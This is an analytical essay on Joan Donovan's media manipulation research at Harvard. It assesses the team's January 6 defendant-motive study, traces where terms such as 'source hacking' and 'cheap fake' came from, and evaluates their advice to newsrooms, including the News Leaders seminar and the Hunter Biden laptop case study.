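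The team's most detailed study of a single crowd is about that attack. In *President Trump Is Calling Us to Fight*, Donovan, Fagan and Lee (2022) analysed 469 court documents on 417 defendants to find out why they had taken part. Most of the documents were statements of facts or affidavits by law enforcement officers. The researchers added 51 sentencing memoranda to include some of the defence's side. The paper's subtotals do not add up to 469.

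The researchers began with seventeen possible reasons for storming the building, added and merged categories as they read, and finished with fifteen. Coders applied these to defendants' posts, private messages and recorded remarks, and to paraphrases by FBI agents and lawyers. A defendant could be assigned more than one reason.

Support for Trump and the belief that the 2020 election was rigged were the most common motives, with 86 defendants each (20.62%). They were followed by a wish for revolution, civil war or secession (33 defendants), the chance to be part of history (31), peaceful protest (29) and a general interest in violence (26). QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a secret ring of satanic paedophiles, appeared in only 17 defendants' files, which surprised the researchers because its followers had been prominent in pictures of the attack.

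These numbers are smaller than the publicity suggested. WBUR (2022) reported that Trump was the main motive for most of the attackers. The paper does not give the overlap between the two leading groups, but even if no one belonged to both, they would make up only 41% of the defendants. The Harvard Crimson correctly called 20.6% a plurality, but it described the belief in a rigged election as those defendants' "primary reason", although the coding did not rank reasons. The legal commentator Jonathan Turley, in his post *Harvard Study* (2022), emphasised that only 8% wanted a civil war and treated this as evidence against calling the riot an insurrection.

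That inference is weak too, because a defendant may have had a motive that the affidavit does not mention. Donovan and colleagues made this point about QAnon, suggesting that officers may have thought a suspect's beliefs irrelevant to the charges. Coders could also record a motive on little evidence. For instance, they counted a photograph of a defendant in a "Make America Great Again" cap towards support for Trump. Donovan and colleagues reported no measure of how often the coders agreed, and they warned readers not to generalise from the percentages to the whole crowd.

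The team introduced the term "networked incitement" in the study. Donovan later defined it in the Scientific American article *How Networked Incitement Fueled the January 6 Capitol Insurrection* as influential figures inciting large-scale political violence through social media. She distinguished it from incitement in the legal sense, in which an inflammatory statement comes immediately before the unlawful act or creates a dangerous situation. Trump, by contrast, had invited people to Washington in a series of posts over several weeks. She also wrote that the defendants had "overwhelmingly" cited support for him, but the study's figures do not confirm this.

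The best evidence for networked incitement is the 35 instances the researchers recorded of defendants saying they were acting on Trump's orders. Kelly Meggs, a member of the Oath Keepers militia who was later convicted of seditious conspiracy, wrote on Facebook that Trump "called us all to the Capitol". He was responding to Trump's tweet three days earlier promising that the protest would be "wild". Posts like this show that some people took an invitation as an order. But the 2022 definition also involves using several platforms to "command and control" a movement "in the moment of action", which the study did not measure. The researchers point out that the riot ended after Trump tweeted that people should go home, but one tweet is weak evidence that he commanded the crowd.

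### Where the words came from

Donovan's team did not invent all of this vocabulary, and mostly did not claim to. *Source Hacking* credits Becca Lewis, Matt Goerzen and P. M. Krafft as co-authors of individual cases. It also credits the term "data craft" to Acker, whose 2018 study *Data Craft* examines how people manipulate social media metadata, such as account names and follower counts, to look legitimate. Krafft and Donovan later developed the idea of evidence collages in an academic article, *Disinformation by Design* (2020).

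The origin of "cheap fake" is less clear. Data & Society's summary of the 2019 report says that Paris and Donovan coined it, and they used it in a June 12, 2019 Slate article that MIT's *Slowing down footage* quotes. Two weeks earlier, however, Chesney, Citron and Jurecic (2019) wrote in *About That Pelosi Video* that such fakes were "now sometimes called cheapfakes or shallowfakes". At about the same time, CBS News described it as a term that cybersecurity experts used. Paris and Donovan may have been using the word in talks or conversation before anyone printed it. Their clearer contribution was to define it and to place the techniques on one spectrum.

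"Trading up the chain" is older than the team. It means placing material in small outlets or on social media so that larger outlets or politicians repeat it. The Media Manipulation Casebook's code book defines the phrase without crediting anyone, but the marketing strategist Ryan Holiday had used it in *Trust Me, I'm Lying* (2012), his book about getting stories into the press through blogs. In 2017, Marwick and Lewis's *Media Manipulation and Disinformation Online* described far-right groups targeting bloggers, journalists and influencers in a similar way and called this "attention hacking". The name "source hacking" may be partly based on that term.

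| Origin | Term | Who introduced or developed it |
|---|---|---|
| Coined by the team | Source hacking, viral sloganeering, leak forgery | Donovan and Friedberg |
| | Networked incitement | Donovan, Fagan and Lee |
| | Networked faction | Probably the team; the code book credits nobody else |
| Developed with others | Evidence collage | Donovan and Friedberg, with Krafft |
| | Keyword squatting | Donovan and Friedberg, with Goerzen and Lewis; adapted from "domain squatting", the practice of buying up web addresses to resell |
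| | Cheap fake | Paris and Donovan defined it; the word may be older |
| Borrowed | Trading up the chain | Ryan Holiday |
| | Data craft | Amelia Acker |
| | Data void: a search term that returns few results, or poor ones | Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd |
| | Butterfly attack: posing as members of a group in order to discredit it | Patrick Ryan, who says he ran such campaigns in 2013 |
| | Meme war | Users of 4chan and Reddit, who spoke of a "Great Meme War" during the 2016 election |

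### Manipulation or ordinary persuasion?

Only some of these terms describe deception. A forged leak is deceptive by definition, but the code book's definition of a meme war includes persuading people and building a community, which covers much of what political parties do online. Trading up the chain can involve true or false information. For example, a charity's press officer does it by giving a story to a local paper in the hope that a national one will follow.

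The team later broadened its definition of "viral sloganeering". *Source Hacking* applied the term only to "reactionary talking points". A year later, the Media Manipulation Casebook's code book extended it to "provocative, revolutionary or reactionary" ones. This removed a political slant from the definition, but it also made it cover almost any memorable protest slogan.

The terms are broad, which is consistent with the team's position that manipulation is not inherently good or bad. This breadth causes problems when the terms are used outside the code book. Donovan and Friedberg wanted platforms to label manipulation campaigns publicly, and most people would take such a label as an accusation. They also wrote that "we cannot measure intent" and proposed to measure harm instead. But harm does not distinguish deception from persuasion, since an honest slogan can hurt people and a forged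 document may fool nobody.

Concealment is a better test, and it fits most of the eight cases. The people behind the campus flyers hid their politics, opponents of antifa ran the fake antifa accounts, and the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company, posed as Black activists on Facebook. The test fits "Jobs Not Mobs" poorly, because apart from the misleading clips and the bots, whose operators nobody identified, that case looks much like supporters writing a slogan that their candidate liked. None of the eight cases is a left-wing campaign, so *Source Hacking* doesn't show whether Donovan and Friedberg would have called the same behaviour manipulation if the left had done it.

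## How did the team reach newsrooms and researchers, and what changed?

Donovan's team mainly advised journalists to consider whether covering a manipulation campaign would help it, and to find out where material from the internet came from before relying on it. The team took this advice to some of the most senior editors in the United States, but newsrooms that changed their practice as a result are hard to find. A case study that the team gave those editors, about Hunter Biden's laptop, looks worse now than it did then.

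### From silence to amplification

In June 2018 Donovan and danah boyd, the founder of Data & Society, published an op-ed in the Guardian, *The case for quarantining extremist ideas*. They urged editors to consider "strategic silence" about white supremacists. Outlets that could not argue that their reporting served a just and ethical society "must opt for silence", they wrote, as quoted by the blog Read Write Respond. They did not claim to have invented the phrase, and the idea is about a century old. According to the Nieman Reports feature *When you see me on the news, you'll know who I am*, Black newspapers kept a "dignified silence" about the Ku Klux Klan in the 1920s, and Jewish organisations later pressed editors to "quarantine" American Nazis.

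The feature gives two historical examples of coverage helping extremists. In 1921 the New York World ran an investigation of the Klan and printed a picture of its secret membership application, which thousands of readers tore out and used to join. In the 1960s, boyd and Donovan say, the American Nazi Party recruited more members where local papers covered it than where Jewish groups had persuaded them not to. The Klan example is strong because the application form came from the newspaper. The Nazi comparison is weaker because papers may have written more about the party where it was already growing.

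By 2019 Donovan and boyd had changed their emphasis. *Stop the Presses?* traced how journalists had learned to handle white supremacist violence and suicide, and argued for "strategic amplification", which means choosing what to cover, and how, with the effects of the coverage in mind. They asked the same of platform companies, whose search engines and recommendation systems now determine much of what people see. This was a sensible change, because so many other people might now publish a story that a local editor can no longer keep it from most of the town, as one could in the 1960s.

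boyd had explained the mechanism to the Online News Association, a journalists' organisation, in a 2018 talk, *Media Manipulation, Strategic Amplification, and Responsible Journalism*. Her main example was "crisis actor", the term conspiracy theorists use for survivors of mass shootings who, they claim, are only pretending. In boyd's account, the manipulators wanted reporters to deny the claim. People who distrust the press would then look up the unfamiliar phrase and find videos that conspiracy theorists had prepared for them.

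Some evidence suggests that news coverage prompts people to search. After a man drove a van into pedestrians in Toronto in 2018, news reports named the obscure misogynistic subculture he belonged to, and searches for it rose twentyfold in a day, though most of the people searching were probably just curious. Some research suggests that corrections seldom make people believe a falsehood more firmly. This weakens the case for leaving a false claim unanswered, but it doesn't refute boyd, because her argument depends on what a few receptive people find when they search.

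### When to publish

Much of the practical advice came from Whitney Phillips. Phillips's *The Oxygen of Amplification*, which Data & Society published the month before the Guardian op-ed, drew on interviews with 50 people who knew the news media well. The reporters among them readily listed the dangers of both publicising extremists and ignoring them. Coverage could make a fringe group look important and encourage further harassment, but if they held back, the group's ideas might spread unchallenged or a less knowledgeable reporter might get to the story first.

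Phillips recommended three tests: whether the story has spread beyond the community where it began, whether covering it would do some social good, and whether the coverage could hurt someone. She credited the first, the "tipping point", to earlier writers. In its 2020 article for Nieman Reports, Donovan's team asked very similar questions: whether a campaign could cause real harm, whether influential people were spreading it, and whether many people seemed to be falling for it. The team also tied the decision to its life cycle model, arguing that journalists should rarely be the ones to start stage 3, in which prominent outsiders respond, unless a campaign has become popular out of public view and is about to do harm.

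Once a story is worth covering, the team advised reporters to:

- begin with what is true, briefly debunk what is false, and return to what is known;
- explain who is behind the campaign, where they planned it and whom it hurts;
- avoid linking to the operators' accounts and websites.

The weakness of the tipping point is that any large outlet can push a story past it. The team accepted that staying silent is pointless once other news organisations are amplifying a campaign, so in practice the least careful newsroom decides when the others may publish. Editors also have to guess how far a story would spread without their coverage.

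The advice in *Source Hacking* on checking evidence is easier to defend. Donovan and Friedberg told newsrooms to look for corroboration before reporting on a social media campaign, and to create a job verifying the chain of evidence behind it. Someone in that job might have noticed that two screenshots in the Charlottesville collage probably came from one phone. But Phillips's interviewees described interns and freelancers rushing to meet story and traffic quotas, and a newsroom run that way is unlikely to pay for a specialist who slows everyone down.

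### What silence can hide

Erik Wemple, the Washington Post's media critic, objected that withholding a public figure's false tweet, or information about a gunman, "starts to run into the public's right to know" and can suppress legitimate reporting. The filmmaker Errol Morris asked who would have the authority to decide.

Phillips replied that editors already make such decisions. They leave out details of suicides to avoid encouraging imitators, and they have kept quiet about kidnapped colleagues, including David Rohde of the New York Times. She wanted reporters to pay more attention to the people extremists attack, and did not consider this censorship. boyd answered that choosing what to amplify "is not the same as curtailing someone's ability to speak".

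boyd's reply deals with the rights of speakers, but Wemple was worried about readers. Phillips's examples come closer to answering him. Readers can understand a massacre without repeatedly seeing the killer's face, and a blackout about a kidnapping ends when the hostage is safe. Political stories are harder. The detail that an editor holds back may be the news itself, and the editor often has to decide before anyone knows whether it is true.

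### The seminar for editors

The team reached journalists through channels they use to learn from one another. Donovan wrote a chapter on the life cycle for the *Verification Handbook*, a manual for reporters who investigate disinformation. She took part in three sessions at the Online News Association's 2019 conference, including one on networked factions and another on deepfakes, and discussed how reporters should cover mass shootings on PBS News Hour. In 2021 she and Collins-Dexter wrote in the Columbia Journalism Review that right-wing media had used keyword squatting to dominate searches for "1619" and "critical race theory".

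The News Leaders program was the most ambitious of these efforts, because it trained people who could change a newsroom's rules. The team thought it unreasonable to expect every journalist to master research on propaganda, so it decided to train their bosses, the Shorenstein Center explained. The program ran from fall 2021 to spring 2023. The Shorenstein Center announced a first cohort of 13, including the president of NBC News, the editor in chief of CNN Digital and the executive editors of Axios and The Atlantic. Later cohorts included the executive editor of the Associated Press and the head of opinion at the New York Times (Shorenstein Center, 2022). Rohde, whose kidnapping had become a standard example of justified silence, was in the third cohort (Shorenstein Center, *Fall 2022 News Leaders Summit Cohort*).

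Each group met for a semester with Donovan, Dreyfuss, Faris and the center's director, Nancy Gibbs. In the first semester, they held off-the-record Zoom meetings on Friday afternoons. The participants read and debated case studies, compared problems and worked on procedures for their own newsrooms. The Knight Foundation paid for the program, and Craig Newmark Philanthropies had added a gift by the second cohort. The program continued after TaSC closed and became a core project of the Shorenstein Center in September 2023.

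The center's announcements describe the participants' careers in detail but do not name a procedure the groups wrote or a newsroom that adopted one. Sewell Chan, who attended the first semester and became editor in chief of the Texas Tribune, said the program "helped me understand the new forms of mischief making and lie peddling". He saw no political slant in it. He also said he found "misinformation" a loaded term and preferred precise descriptions.

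### The laptop

Chan was speaking to Ben Smith, then the New York Times media columnist, who had obtained the reading for the first session. It was a case study of a story the New York Post published in October 2020, three weeks before the presidential election. The Post had emails from a laptop that a Delaware repair shop owner said Joe Biden's son Hunter had left at his shop, and it presented them as evidence of corruption by Joe Biden. The paper got the material through Rudy Giuliani, Trump's lawyer. Twitter blocked links to the story, then quickly reversed its decision, and Facebook limited the story's spread. The Wall Street Journal, which Trump's aides had also approached, investigated but could not show that Joe Biden had tried to change US policy to enrich a relative, and it declined to tell the story the way the aides wanted.

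In *Inside the 'Misinformation' Wars* (November 2021), Smith quoted the case study's summary, which treated the limited coverage as a success and a lesson in "the power of social media and news organizations to mitigate media manipulation campaigns". Smith thought the episode was an ordinary dirty trick, like those seen late in most presidential campaigns. He argued that "misinformation" meant little more in this case than material from Trump's aides, and that "media manipulation" could describe any attempt to influence the news by people whose politics one dislikes.

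Dreyfuss told Smith, as the team usually did, that media manipulation is "not necessarily nefarious". Donovan said that misinformation has a precise meaning, "false information that's being spread", and that the case study was supposed to start a conversation and leave readers unresolved. She denied that "misinformation" was a left-wing label, and traced modern disinformation to the Yes Men, anti-corporate activists known for faking company announcements. Her example partly makes up for the absence of left-wing campaigns from *Source Hacking*.

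Donovan had sounded more certain a year earlier. On election day in 2020, she said on Harvard Kennedy School's PolicyCast that the repair shop story "stinks of tradecraft" and found it hard to believe that a rich man would take a laptop there. She also made the better point that forgers sometimes slip fake documents into real leaks and that experts had not yet been able to examine the drive.

The laptop was Hunter Biden's, as FBI investigators had concluded in 2019. Forensic analysts later authenticated some of the emails, including both emails in the Post's first report. In June 2024 prosecutors used the laptop as evidence at his trial on gun charges. FBI agent Erika Jensen testified that its serial number matched Apple's records, according to The Washington Times (2024), and Biden's lawyer did not object to its admission, the Washington Examiner reported. As the blog emptywheel emphasised,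 Jensen had not checked the files for tampering, so her testimony does not authenticate everything on the drive. Fact-checkers who accepted that the laptop was Hunter Biden's still found no proof in it of wrongdoing by Joe Biden.

Smith was right about the label, because the authenticated emails were not misinformation by Donovan's own definition, though the Post's conclusion about Joe Biden went well beyond what they showed. "Media manipulation" fits better because it covers genuine leaks. It is not a perfect fit, since the team also looked for concealment and the Post had disclosed Giuliani's role.

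The case study's summary also gave news organisations and platforms joint credit, although they had acted differently. The Journal followed the advice in *Source Hacking* by looking for corroboration and not going beyond what it found. Twitter stopped people from sharing a story whose emails turned out to be genuine, the danger Wemple had described. Smith admitted to a similar mistake. In 2021 he had treated the theory that Covid-19 leaked from a laboratory as suspect because of who was promoting it, and scientists later debated it seriously.

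Mathew Ingram defended the team's field in CJR's *Political misinformation, and a matter of scale*. He agreed that people use "misinformation" carelessly and that dirty tricks have always been part of politics, but argued that recommendation algorithms now spread far more falsehoods than reporters can check, reaching millions of people almost at once. This is a good argument for studying platforms, but it hardly applies to the laptop case, in which the platforms had restricted the story.

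Donovan does not seem to have changed her mind. In an April 2022 tweet, which Fox News reproduced in a hostile report on TaSC's closure, she called the laptop "the most popular straw man question" at a disinformation conference. By then the New York Times and other outlets had authenticated material from it, and the case could have been useful in a seminar on how newsrooms handle uncertain evidence. Editors and platforms had been cautious for understandable reasons, and some had still made mistakes.

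### Who used the work

Some of the evidence for the team's wider reach shows only that people knew about it. GLAAD, an American LGBTQ advocacy group, hosts a copy of the Media Manipulation Casebook's code book, but that does not show that anyone used it to code cases. DISARM, a shared framework for describing disinformation tactics, has an entry for Data & Society's Media Manipulation Initiative in its directory of organisations. The entry, *Data & Society Research Institute*, lists source hacking among the Initiative's subjects, but does not show that DISARM took any of its categories from Donovan's team.

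Teachers went further. Students in Blevins's journalism course practised the methods in Friedberg's primer, which is adoption, though on a small scale. MERLOT, an online library of teaching materials, recommends the Casebook for courses from general education to graduate school. Its reviewers suggest that instructors work through one case with the life cycle and then have students analyse another. They praised the definitions and the coding but thought that the case studies "appear to lack objectivity". Smith raised a similar concern about one case, while the reviewers were assessing the collection as a teaching tool.

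"Cheap fake" has probably spread most widely of the terms the team helped to define. The News Literacy Project and fact-checkers in the Philippines have both used it to classify election fakes. That counts as adoption even if they never read the 2019 report, though Paris and Donovan may deserve only part of the credit.

Donovan also helped give other researchers a place to publish. According to PolicyCast, she and the political scientist Matthew Baum launched the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review in 2020. Smith and Matsakis (2023) reported in *Inside Harvard's misinformation meltdown* that she sat on the journal's editorial board but did not oversee it. In December 2021 the journal retracted a paper that had accused the group American Descendants of Slavery of "disinformation creep", because the paper's conclusions rested on a few selected tweets. Donovan said she had no part in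 publishing it.

### Did newsrooms change?

News organisations became more careful about mass killers. The Nieman Reports feature cites a study of 6,337 stories about the 2019 mosque shootings in Christchurch, New Zealand, which found that only 14% of American publications named the gunman and almost none linked to his manifesto. That is close to what Donovan and boyd recommended, but victims' families and police had been asking for the same thing for years. Tom Teves, whose son died in the 2012 cinema shooting in Aurora, Colorado, challenged the CNN anchor Anderson Cooper on air within days about naming killers, and Cooper later made a policy of not doing so. An Oregon sheriff publicly refused to name a gunman in 2015, three years before the Guardian op-ed.

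Political coverage is a better test of the team's influence, because fewer other groups were pushing for restraint there. That coverage had changed much less by 2019. Media Matters, a progressive research organisation, found that when news outlets tweeted Trump's false claims, they failed to rebut them 65% of the time. But before the 2018 midterm elections, MSNBC chose not to broadcast a Trump speech about migrants live, and the New York Times podcast *The Daily* played down his remarks on immigration.

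In 2020 the press treated Hunter Biden's laptop far more cautiously than it had treated Hillary Clinton's emails four years earlier. On PolicyCast with Donovan, Baum attributed this to what journalists had learned from 2016. Many of them had come to regret their coverage of the emails without Harvard's influence, and the News Leaders program began only a year after the laptop story. Donovan's articles and talks may have helped some editors explain a caution they already felt.

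Donovan now co-directs the Critical Internet Studies Institute. Its work in 2026 has included a workshop on investigations and, in September, a briefing on opposition to data centers.
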